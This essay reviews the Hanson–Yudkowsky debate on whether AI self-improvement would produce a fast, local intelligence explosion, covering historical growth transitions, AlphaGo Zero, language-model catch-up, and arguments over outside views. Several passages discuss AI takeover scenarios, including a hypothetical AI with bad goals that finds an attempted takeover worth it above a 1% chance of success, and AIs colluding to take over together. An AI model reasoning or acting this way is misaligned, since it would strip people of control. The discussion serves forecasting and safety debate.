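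Waiting for experiments could slow AI research today, just as waiting would slow the emulated engineers. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If discoveries depend on such experiments, cleverer AI researchers would still have to wait for chips. Some better algorithms may also work only on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which ability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With ten units of compute, ability stops at 100, however good the algorithms become.

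Better AI can earn money to buy more chips, so these limits may not last. But this feedback loop depends on customers, chip factories and power stations. It is the sort of growth Hanson had in mind, and it is much slower than an AI editing its own code.

AI research might also speed up a great deal with little effect on the wider economy, at least at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help an AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that produce economic output, and only the first kind has to improve for the research loop to continue. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The start of the process Yudkowsky described could therefore fail to show up in world output, Hanson's measure of growth.

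Yudkowsky later remarked that deep learning, the method behind current AI, had advanced earlier and faster than the view he defended against Hanson implied. Hanson had been further off. In chapter 44, he calls it "pure fantasy" to think that one could get human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Current systems learned largely from human writing, which is richer than raw data, but they needed far less hand-built knowledge than he expected.

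Deep learning's rapid progress is not evidence for an intelligence explosion, because most of it came from human researchers using rapidly growing amounts of computing power. The progress also resembles an outcome that Yudkowsky had thought unlikely. In chapter 37, he described programmers improving an AI fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability, even though the AI could not improve itself. He said this outcome would count against his view to some degree.

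Yudkowsky ruled out the possibility that programmers could take an AI well past the level of a very smart human and see it keep improving smoothly, with no insight into its own workings and no intelligence explosion. Current systems' abilities are too uneven to settle whether he was right. Cunningham and colleagues report that these systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

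## Whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest

Even a very fast intelligence explosion would leave no single winner if rival projects improved about as quickly. Hanson expected them to keep up, and he based this on a second argument from history. As he read the record, the pioneers of each new growth mode had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the pioneers of the previous mode.

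### What earlier pioneers gained

Hanson collected his evidence in *History of Transition Inequality*, a post he published on Overcoming Bias the day before *Outside View of Singularity*. He mostly counted descendants. The first many-celled organisms probably formed a tiny lineage, but their descendants came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Everyone alive today descends from a few thousand early humans at most. The first farmers did less well, because the locals learned to farm fast enough to survive. After farming reached Europe, Africa and Bali, the invading farmers accounted for only about 20% to 50% of the population.

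The pioneers of industry gained even less by this measure. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive in 2008 descended from them. He concluded that Western Europeans had multiplied their share by less than 2.5. (His own figures give a limit of about 2.8.)

Descendants are a poor measure of power, as one commenter pointed out. Hanson himself noted that Western Europeans had gained more in output than in numbers. In the early twentieth century, a handful of European countries ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, although few of the people there had European ancestors. People who fear an AI takeover worry about control, and by that measure it is doubtful that the pioneers of industry gained less than the pioneers of farming. The oldest case is also doubtful. Another commenter objected that multicellular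 organisms dominate only the small part of life that people find interesting to look at.

### Why the gains might have shrunk

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested three reasons for the decline. One is that the economy came to double in fewer generations. Suppose an advantage lasts for one doubling time and gives pioneers 1% more surviving children per 25-year generation. The hunting economy took about 10,000 generations to double, long enough for the pioneers to replace everyone else many times over. The farming economy took 36 generations, so its pioneers would gain 43%. The industrial economy doubles in less than one generation, so its pioneers would gain 0.6%.

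Hanson admitted that this reason depends on the length of a generation. A software generation could be as short as the time it takes to copy a program. If copying takes an hour and the economy doubles every month, each doubling contains about 720 generations, and the same 1% advantage would multiply the pioneers' share relative to the rest by nearly 1,300. The copies would need computers to run on, so real growth would be slower, but the number of generations no longer supports Hanson's conclusion.

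Hanson had more confidence in his other two reasons. The first was that people became steadily better at learning from each other. Where lineages cannot share information, a new insight spreads only as its holders displace everyone else. As learning improved, the holders displaced fewer of their neighbours. The second was that people came to depend on each other over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. Hanson inferred that the unit of the revolution had been Western Europe, and that small groups would find it harder to displace others as the whole world became interdependent.

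The British example can support either side, because it also includes outsiders who fell behind. The more an AI company needs its rivals, and the more easily they can copy it, the more it resembles Britain among its neighbours rather than Western Europe among the other regions. A reader of Hanson's post thought rivals would find copying hard. Farming and industrial methods are difficult to keep secret, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only what the AI produces.

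### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had imagined a company with almost exactly this plan, called UberTool, and he opened the main debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book with it. UberTool develops tools that people can use to improve its other tools, so that they use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. Hanson thought such cycles were common and contributed to ordinary growth, but that especially favourable ones usually ran out quickly. UberTool sells a few minor patents and keeps its best tools for its own developers. When its costs are low enough, it enters most of the world's industries at once.

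Yudkowsky answered that a company like UberTool would need an innovation comparable to the appearance of animal or human brains. He thought farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust UberTool if it talked about return on investment, because its founders would not be acting as if they believed in their plan.

The next day Hanson described the person he thought had come closest to trying it. In 1962 the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team could take over the world, but Hanson asked what odds of that would have been reasonable.

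Engelbart's team displaced almost nobody. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his staff dispersed. His tools did not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them.

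This is a good example, but it is only one, and a team that loses its funding is weak evidence of what a richer team could do in private. Hanson's explanation is more persuasive than the outcome. He also said that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he could not recall one that had done so with tools that improve tools.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took the example more seriously after reading the beginning of Engelbart's 1962 paper, and in chapter 24 he explained why he thought the plan could not have worked.

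Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a computer could help with. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer's brain still has to come up with good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart thought that fighting the typewriter took ten times as much of the effort as it really did, an expected improvement of 20% would really be only 2%. Engelbart had also pictured users as able as himself. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. Over more than a year, 43 people had some influence on the menu, and the result was a couple of hundred lines of code and a menu that looked very unimpressive.

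The size of the outside world was a further obstacle. Suppose the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people working on computers as the team does. If a 50% gain in the team's productivity leads to a further 10% gain and then a 1% gain, the team becomes about 1.67 times as productive, and its output rises from 0.1% of everyone else's to less than 0.17%. And if a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by just 0.5%.

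Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that a team like Engelbart's could not have outpaced the rest of the world. He thought an AI could, because it might take over the intellectual work for which the team depended on outsiders. If each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, Yudkowsky wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands." To pull ahead of the rest of the world, a project must contain as much as possible of whatever drives its progress. Otherwise it can improve only a small part of the process and has no realistic hope of outpacing it.

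In chapter 25 Yudkowsky conceded that no group or country had turned a lead in computing into a takeover, even though computers help people design better computers. Engelbart still had to buy chips from a chip maker and electricity from a power company. Yudkowsky thought advanced nanotechnology might remove this dependence on suppliers, since a factory that could build things from atoms could make its own solar cells and spare parts.

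Hanson replied with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists were too fond of small, self-sufficient groups. For example, they imagined space colonies that made everything they needed, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wanted one. He argued that isolated groups were becoming more capable, but groups that traded were improving too and remained far ahead.

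Yudkowsky pointed out that computers rarely sent hard calculations to distant specialized processors, even though sending information costs almost nothing. That is less true now that AI developers do most of their computing in large data centres full of specialized chips. They generally buy or rent these chips from other companies, so an AI that could do all the research would still depend on those suppliers.

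### Takeovers without trade

In a comment on Hanson's third post, Yudkowsky asked him how Engelbart's case differed from the two times a takeover of the world had succeeded, meaning the first replicator and the rise of humans. The first replicator had no partners to trade improvements with, and chimpanzees got no share of what made humans successful. If these cases count, a single winner has emerged before.

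Hanson thought early humans were a poor guide to AI. In a comment on chapter 18, he wrote that species can hardly exchange useful genes, so when early humans stumbled on some key change to the brain, it could spread only as humans themselves spread. But people also imitate and talk to each other, which has limited how much the first person to have an idea can gain. He asked what would stop ideas from spreading in the same way among AIs.

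Yudkowsky thought AIs could be more like separate species than like neighbouring countries, because they might be unable to share improvements. People can copy a plough because they have similar brains. An improvement to an AI's mind might be useless to a mind with a different design, and a human could not install a better method of thinking.

In chapter 4, Hanson had already listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor beats the others. Yudkowsky accepted all of them after Hanson reworded a sentence, and he added several more. The table shows those that matter most here.

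| Factor | Who proposed it | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Hanson | Larger |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Hanson | Larger |
| Competitors have very different designs | Yudkowsky | Larger |
| A competitor's output quickly improves its own design or resources | Yudkowsky | Larger |
| Competitors need inputs from each other | Hanson | Smaller |
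| Information leaks | Hanson | Smaller |
| Competitors share standards | Hanson | Smaller |

Yudkowsky thought that feedback from output to design and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson did not see why an AI would build on earlier wins any more than a human team with good tools would. He thought information leaked much more easily than it had early in the history of life, partly because of shared standards. Their disagreement about which past events resemble AI was therefore also about how freely AIs would exchange what they learned.

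### Whether AIs could share what they learn

Yudkowsky makes his fullest case for barriers between AIs in chapter 37. He imagines two AIs that see an apple for the first time and each form their own concept of it. Even if they run the same code, each then stores its thoughts in what is effectively a private language, so they need a special common language to exchange knowledge directly. The barrier is much higher between AIs with different designs. In 2008, a programmer writing a new AI could sometimes get raw data from elsewhere, but would not buy knowledge that another program had already learned.

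Improvements to code would face the same problem. Yudkowsky allowed that sophisticated AIs might understand each other's improvements well enough to adapt them. But such AIs could also do AI theory, and he expected the explosion to have begun by then.

Hanson answered in chapter 44 that new technologies usually begin in many different forms and then converge. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail once looked like reasonable alternatives. Researchers with grand visions try incompatible approaches, but companies that want to sell software work much harder to match standards. He expected that groups that shared enough to accumulate improvements would beat loners who started from scratch.

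Hanson also thought that an AI would need an enormous amount of content. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. If Lenat was right, a small team with a clever design would be at a disadvantage against groups that pooled their knowledge.

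Yudkowsky thought nearly everything in Cyc was fake knowledge. He proposed replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that if someone did the same to every word a person spoke or heard, the person could no longer hold a conversation, so the test could not show whether a system had the knowledge that conversation requires.

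Language models have since borne out parts of both views. Developers needed nothing like Cyc to build them, but Hanson had also said that AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and training on human writing comes close to that. Every developer can get much of that writing, so it is hard for any one of them to gain a lasting lead from it. Designs also converged, as Hanson expected, since most language models are versions of one design, the transformer.

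Finding a shared language for AIs turned out to be less of a problem than Yudkowsky thought. Language models can all read and write English, so developers can train one model on another's answers. This is slower than transferring what a model has learned directly, which is still hard, as in the example of the apple. Developers usually cannot copy the numbers that one model has learned into a model with a different design.

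Sharing between AIs would not necessarily protect people. Yudkowsky imagined AIs that traded every improvement among themselves while humans were left out, like a country in which nobody could invest. Even brain emulations might fall behind, because the human brain is tangled and was not designed to be upgraded. He thought several AIs with bad goals might reach a compromise and take over together. So even if Hanson was right that no single project would win, people might still lose control.

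### Whether they would want to

AIs in Engelbart's position might also prefer to keep their improvements to themselves. Yudkowsky thought human scientists shared things like the mouse partly because they had similar values and were not competing for one overwhelming prize. In a comment on chapter 27, he gave a hypothetical example of an AI with bad goals that has just gained a decisive lead. The AI values sharing its technology and trading at 10, and taking over the universe at 1,000. If a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, it does better on average by attempting one whenever its chance of success is above 1%.

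The numbers show why such an AI might refuse to trade once it has a decisive lead, but not how it would get that lead. They also leave out any rival that could punish it or offer it a better deal.

Hanson was more worried that people would convince themselves they had to fight. He warned that a "total war" exists whenever a substantial group believes it does, and that people can see almost any large new technology this way. He wanted the first companies with brain emulations to seek ordinary profits and depend on one another. Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total war" because a winner could take everything without any combat. He thought these technologies would naturally produce one winner unless someone found a way to prevent it.

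Hanson did describe one case in which a group could gain enormous wealth. If computers could already run emulations for far less than human wages when one group suddenly made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain, that group could put vast numbers of emulated workers to use at once. If cheap enough computers were the last requirement to be met, emulations would arrive more gradually and no one would gain such an advantage.

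Two guest authors, Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller, disagreed about whether money would let rivals catch up. Shulman argued that if only one project knew how to make emulations cheaply, it would earn a much higher return on research than anyone else. Miller replied that a rival with a worse design could still borrow all it needed if investors expected it to make a profit eventually. Shulman answered that this works only where lenders trust the courts to enforce their contracts, and that a successful project might be beyond the reach of any court. He also thought a government with a short lead might use it to prevent competition, without waiting to grow larger than the rest of the world.

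### What AlphaGo Zero showed

The argument came up again in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from human experts' games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and used one neural network instead of two. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet.

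Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program had become better. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson's view relied on such knowledge to keep any one AI from advancing too quickly. He also thought Hanson had expected AI builders to need many components from many specialized companies, which would make it hard for a single laboratory to pull far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. If nobody else could build such a program, he thought the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's unmatched expertise, or both.

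The speed also impressed Yudkowsky. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without improving their own code. He had lost money betting against progress this fast. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

Hanson had answered a similar claim about an earlier version of AlphaGo. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that a small, secret team can often innovate well in one product, and that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference. But he said that big innovations are rare and that most of the value comes from many small ones. In 2017 he added that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that architecture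 can matter a great deal for a single simple tool, but that people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of tools. He doubted that finding the last tool would let one team outdo the rest of the world across the whole economy.

Hanson had made a similar argument about cities in 2010. Land in the New York area is worth trillions of dollars because of how people there have organized themselves, but nobody expects a planner to discover a theory of cities and use it to build a city that is suddenly vastly better. Cities work well because many of their details are right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

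AlphaGo Zero was stronger evidence about whether AI needs human knowledge than about whether one project could pull far ahead. It showed that a program could do without accumulated expertise where it can generate its own practice games and the rules decide who won, but most jobs don't meet those conditions. Hanson said better evidence would come from the complexity of very capable AIs with broad abilities, and language models are the closest thing so far. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on Yudkowsky's post years later that much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialized programs.

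But a simple design is also easier to copy. DeepMind published its method, and less than seven months later, in May 2018, Facebook released a free program that was based on the method and had beaten top professionals. As Yudkowsky said, a laboratory may not need a whole market of suppliers to build such a system, but its rivals also need fewer suppliers.

### How much a lead of a few months matters

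So far information has leaked between projects much as Hanson expected, and developers of language models have usually caught up with each other within about a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept a clear lead for about a year. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and run, and reported similar results on mathematics and programming.

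These leads and lags come from a period when people still did most of the research. How a lead changes after that depends on the kind of growth that follows. Suppose two projects follow the earlier growth equation, dI/dt = k·I^r, with the same starting values as before, but one starts a year earlier and neither copies the other. The table shows how far ahead the leader is at different times after its own start.

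| Strength of feedback (r) | After 1 year | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 100% | 1,000% |

The three leads look almost the same after one year. With weak feedback the leader's margin slowly shrinks, and with exponential growth it stays constant. With strong feedback it eventually becomes enormous, although the second project is still only a year behind. All three cases would therefore produce a history of small margins, as long as strong feedback had not been operating for long.

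Hanson could reply that the second project would not wait a year, because it would copy the first. In his argument about generations, he assumed that a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time. If so, a six-month lead would shrink to about one day if the economy doubled every month instead of every 15 years. The leader would be no further ahead than before, provided that its rivals could copy it 180 times as fast.

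Yudkowsky argued that even a one-day lead might be enough to pull far ahead. In his example, the first country to run researchers on computer chips is a day ahead of the others. Its researchers soon learn to run at a million times human speed, which gives them about 2,700 years to think in a day. They could share their method with everyone, but they would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick that made its own researchers ten times as fast.

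Secrecy could also make a lead look smaller than it is. Comparisons of released models leave out any model that a developer keeps for its own use, as UberTool planned to do. Hanson thought that if an explosion took two years and others noticed it after one, they might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of."

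Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. A country without nuclear weapons has nothing close to them, while a country without stealth bombers has slightly worse planes. The post describes AI as more like the bomber except in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which China goes overnight from a six-month lead to having fusion power and starships. It calls those scenarios doubtful as long as computing power often limits AI progress, since a project would need many more chips and could not produce them overnight by thought alone.

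## Why neither accepted the other's reference class

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about method three years before the debate. In October 2005 Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropy mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. He thought an outside view needed data close to *independent and identically distributed*, like repeated tosses of one coin, and that nobody could say when AI would arrive.

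Hanson replied that useful comparisons didn't need anything so strict. He then suggested a reference class for an event that supposedly had none, consisting of cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing existing was similar to it. A forecaster could count how many of those events happened and how long they took. If, say, one in twenty had happened, a forecaster who knew nothing else would start from a 5% probability.

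Hanson's reference class used the claim that AI is unprecedented as the reason for including it. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find when he chose that class. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list of cases in Hanson's class, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on what they wanted to prove. In Kahneman's curriculum project, by contrast, the right class had been obvious before anyone looked at the numbers. Yudkowsky refused to define "obvious", because he expected people to argue that their favourite class fitted the definition.

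His worry about bias is reasonable, and a researcher could reduce it by setting the rules for what counts before looking at any cases. But his refusal to define "obvious" is harder to defend, because others must then rely on a judgment they can't check.

### Plato and the candle

Hanson ended *Outside View of Singularity* by telling readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. This annoyed Yudkowsky enough that he answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), based on an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. The argument is that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, and that life and death are opposites in the same way, so the living must come from the dead and souls must exist in the underworld.

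In Yudkowsky's version, Plato knows the research on planning. When a character called Phaecrinon objects that dying is not like falling asleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view and compares him to a software manager who insists his project will finish on time because his programmers are better than other people's.

Phaecrinon then compares life to a candle, which burns low, goes out, and doesn't light itself again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, since a man grows strong and then weak, as the sun rises and sinks, but Phaecrinon doesn't. Each can call the other a fool for ignoring the outside view, and neither has anything further to say.

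Phaecrinon recommends arguing about what happens inside the process, because two people can then at least disagree about the same thing and perhaps test it. But Yudkowsky ends the dialogue with Plato's reply that they might only be agreeing on folly, and that either of two conflicting outside views might be more reliable than the best inside view. This objection goes unanswered, and it is a good one, because a method that makes an argument easier to conduct may still lead to the wrong conclusion.

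Plato also explains well why people trust engineers who calculate how a new bridge will behave. Engineers have often done this successfully, so the outside view itself supports relying on their calculations. By that standard, there is very little reason to trust causal reasoning about machines that nobody has built. Phaecrinon answers that Greek philosophers' far-fetched analogies have a bad record too.

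One reader, Peter de Blanc, explained the difficulty with Bayes' theorem:

P(H | D, I) ∝ P(H | I) × P(D | H, I)

In de Blanc's view, someone who takes the outside view estimates P(H | I), the probability of the hypothesis given the background information, and ignores D, the data about the case. But nobody has settled which facts count as background and which as data, so a forecaster can get many different answers by moving facts from one to the other.

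Hanson took the dialogue as an attack on his field and asked whether any social scientists were still reading. Yudkowsky replied that he accepted economics as an account of human economies and doubted only its extension to nonhuman minds. He thought a conclusion that depends on both a deep principle and a superficial analogy is only as reliable as the analogy. Another reader likened forecasting from Hanson's series to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four winners.

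### When a pattern is superficial

In November Yudkowsky set out his position in chapter 5 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. He recalled that when they met in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking whether his theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his view of optimization should produce numbers. He explained his reluctance by giving his rules for when to use each kind of reasoning. The table also lists the signs that, according to Phaecrinon, let people recognize each kind of problem.

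| Problem | Example | Method | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can predict every part precisely | The first Moon rocket | Detailed calculation | Engineers routinely predict the results with great precision |
| Many earlier cases had similar causes | A textbook, or Christmas shopping | Outside view | People have often done the same task, and their forecasts are usually too optimistic |
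| The causes are new | Self-improving AI | Weak inside view | People disagree about which past cases are similar |

A software manager can produce the last sign just by disputing which class his project belongs to, since that disagreement is supposed to show that the outside view doesn't apply. Phaecrinon says that such managers are fools and that nothing can be done about them. Yudkowsky also admitted that he constructed this scheme partly after reaching his conclusion.

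His test for a superficial pattern is more useful. He was suspicious when someone extended a pattern past a change in its cause without describing that cause. His example was Moore's law. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the graph to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be designing the chips. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it well past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By then, Yudkowsky thought, much faster minds would be doing the engineering, so progress ought to speed up and the graph would no longer be a good guide.

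Hanson's series is harder to judge by this test. He projected the next jump in growth from the size of earlier ones, which had already come with changes in what drove growth, from foraging to farming to industry. Yudkowsky could answer that similar human brains produced all three. The only jump in the series that followed a large change in brains, the one from animals to humans, is also the one Hanson measured least reliably.

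### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky wondered in chapter 5 how often causal reasoning had beaten this kind of extrapolation, but he couldn't think of a case. Economists have a famous one. In 1958 William Phillips found that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

A simple equation shows what could go wrong:

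u = 6 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

Here u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, all in percent. The numbers are made up. Suppose people expect 2% inflation and the government lets inflation rise to 6%. Wages have not caught up with prices, so firms hire more workers and unemployment falls to 4%. But people eventually come to expect 6% inflation and ask for higher wages. Unemployment then returns to 6%, and the inflation remains.

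Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had made this argument by the late 1960s, before the relationship broke down. In 1975, US unemployment averaged 8.5% while inflation was about 9%. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now called the *Lucas critique*, that a relationship in past data depends partly on how people behaved under the old policy, so it may fail when a new policy changes their behaviour. To predict what a new policy will do, economists need to model the decisions that produce the data.

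Yudkowsky used the Lucas critique against the outside view in section 2.1 of his 2013 technical report. Past growth depended on how human researchers think and how fast, so a forecast based on that growth may fail once machines do the research. This was a good argument to use against Hanson, an economist, because it came from economics and economists had tested it for decades.

The critique is a reason to distrust the old relationship, but it doesn't supply a new one. Friedman and Phelps could predict the failure because they had a well-developed theory of wages and expectations. Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of how minds improve themselves. He also extrapolated across a change in causes himself. He inferred from human evolution that an AI would probably not run into steeply diminishing returns near the human level, although natural selection improved human brains and an AI would improve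 itself by design.

### What makes things similar

Hanson rejected the distinction between deep and superficial patterns because he thought similarity depends on purpose. In chapter 8 he listed about ten purposes for which someone might think about a hammer. To see why you shouldn't hold one up in a lightning storm, for example, you need to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. On this view, a comparison is bad if it uses features that are irrelevant to the question, even if those features are deep inside the object.

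Hanson also thought Yudkowsky had left out most of the ways people reason, because he wrote as if there were only analogies and causal models. Hanson's counterexamples were thinking about a hammer's price or its meaning in a story, neither of which is obviously an analogy or a causal model. When Yudkowsky repeated in a comment that a self-improving AI was unlike anything before it, Hanson asked whether he had completely failed to communicate.

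In chapter 9 Yudkowsky replied that the important question was where an abstraction comes from. People know to keep hammers down in a storm because they already have a tested category of things that conduct electricity. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit, but Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume but would be very annoying to carry. You discover this through causal reasoning, by imagining how you would fit the pin into the tool kit.

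He also gave the example of Socrates, who died by drinking hemlock. You could predict his death from the deaths of other people who drank it, or by working out that the poison would stop his nerves from controlling his muscles, even if you had never seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky wanted to predict AI in the second way. None of Hanson's hammer examples involved learning about a hammer from a group of very different things.

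Yudkowsky objected most to Hanson's use of the single word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. He wrote that grouping them under one word was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there."

The complaint is only partly fair. Hanson had defined the word as a sudden increase in the growth rate, so his argument works without it. His definition also leaves open how large the next increase will be. But his list assumes that growth is the most important thing these events have in common. Someone who cares about who ends up in control, as Yudkowsky did, might well group the same events differently. Hanson himself held that similarity depends on purpose, and by that principle his growth series is better suited to forecasting the speed of the next transition than whether one machine will dominate it.

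### Whose concepts to trust

Hanson's other main argument was that growth economists had tested their concepts, while hardly anyone had tested Yudkowsky's. When one person's new theory conflicts with a well-tested body of work, the theory is usually wrong, so outsiders have good reason to favour the tested concepts.

Yudkowsky accepted that untested abstractions often fail, but he complained in chapter 47 that the rule against relying on them left him with nothing to say. His argument was about what happens when someone redesigns a mind, which economists had never had to study. Hanson's models seemed to him to contain "little black boxes" that were just like people but cheaper to make, and nobody in the models opened a box to make the brain inside bigger or better.

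Hanson found this an odd complaint, because people usually accuse economists of making their agents too unlike humans. Economists often assume that people live forever and never make mistakes, much as physicists assume that surfaces have no friction. In chapter 50 he wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. He also denied leaving out better minds, saying his models could treat them as products whose parts people improve and sell like any others. He said that he and Yudkowsky had been debating how easy those parts are to improve.

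Yudkowsky compared his model of chip designers who run on their own chips with Hanson's model of growth with machine workers. Both covered situations that nobody had observed. He thought his model would do at least as well as Hanson's if readers ignored the conclusions and judged only how far past experience supported the mathematics.

Hanson said that most readers couldn't judge this and that specialists should. He and Yudkowsky then tried to find one. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, an economist who had written a guest post, but Hanson wasn't sure that Miller had done much research on growth. Hanson proposed Garrett Jones, a colleague who specialized in intelligence and growth. Jones had already read Hanson's paper and liked it, and Yudkowsky was wary of a referee who had heard only one side. Hanson offered to email Yudkowsky Jones's opinion, which the chapter does not print.

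Even an impartial economist might not have settled the matter. Yudkowsky had said he would not necessarily trust growth specialists about nonhuman minds, because their profession had never required them to think about any. This is a sensible reason for caution, but Hanson could reply that nobody else, including Yudkowsky, had experience with such minds either.

### How they summed up in 2008

In early December, Hanson wrote in chapter 46 that the main disagreement was over whether growth would be local. This depended on how many powerful insights into the architecture of minds remained undiscovered, and how quickly someone could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a million-fold, which he thought was nowhere near enough for a takeover.

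Hanson returned to the historical comparison in chapter 53. He estimated that an AI would have to become more than 10²⁰ times as capable to go from unimportant to dominant, which he described as sixty doublings. Doing this in a week would require a doubling about every three hours. Few specialists would expect this, nor would someone who relied on the usual historical comparisons. Yudkowsky wanted to compare AI with the origins of life and of human minds, but Hanson asked, "why should we accept this reference?"

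Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had the timetable wrong. Yudkowsky imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to million-fold improvement until it had nanotechnology, and only then the rest. He also thought human thinking had so many visible flaws that correcting them could make the mental part of science a thousand times faster. Hanson answered that a person can notice a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

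Yudkowsky had said he would not extrapolate from past breaks with history, but he relied on them in chapter 47 to explain why he could not believe Hanson's forecast. He objected that the world had "shattered" with the first replicator and again with human intelligence, yet did not shatter a third time in Hanson's future. He was expecting a series of two events to continue, though he didn't make a numerical forecast from it.

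### Reference class tennis

The dispute about method resumed in 2010 on LessWrong, a blog about rationality. A user called taw argued that people should dismiss belief in an intelligence explosion because it belonged with other beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and by taw's count none of those had come true.

Yudkowsky replied in *Outside view as conversation-halter* that taw and Hanson had both taken an outside view and reached completely different forecasts. He called this problem *reference class tennis*, in which each player answers the other's reference class with one of his own. In 2012 he described two more players, Kurzweil and Perry Metzger. The table also includes the class that Yudkowsky said he would choose if he had to play.

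| Player | Reference class | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Jumps in the growth rate | The economy doubles every few weeks, and many people share the gains |
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing much happens |
| Kurzweil, as Yudkowsky described him | Trends like Moore's law | The trends continue and benefit humanity |
| Metzger, as Yudkowsky described him | Evolution | Ruthless competition continues |
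| Yudkowsky | Changes in the nature of optimization | Anyone who expects business as usual looks far too conservative |

Yudkowsky thought people would know which reference class was right only after the outcome. If one AI took over, they would say its rise had been similar to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare the change to the start of farming. If nothing happened, they would compare the prediction of an intelligence explosion to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

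He also questioned the evidence for outside views. Suppose a student expected to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If the student expects to finish the next one 8 days early, you can safely predict about one day, because all four assignments are similar. But this doesn't show that you should stop considering arguments about AI once you have a list of past growth rates.

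One commenter thought the focus on homework was a caricature. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting political events, which are much less alike than school assignments. His finding supports Hanson's approach better than the homework example does, although Tetlock's forecasters had many past political events to learn from, while Hanson had only three or four growth transitions.

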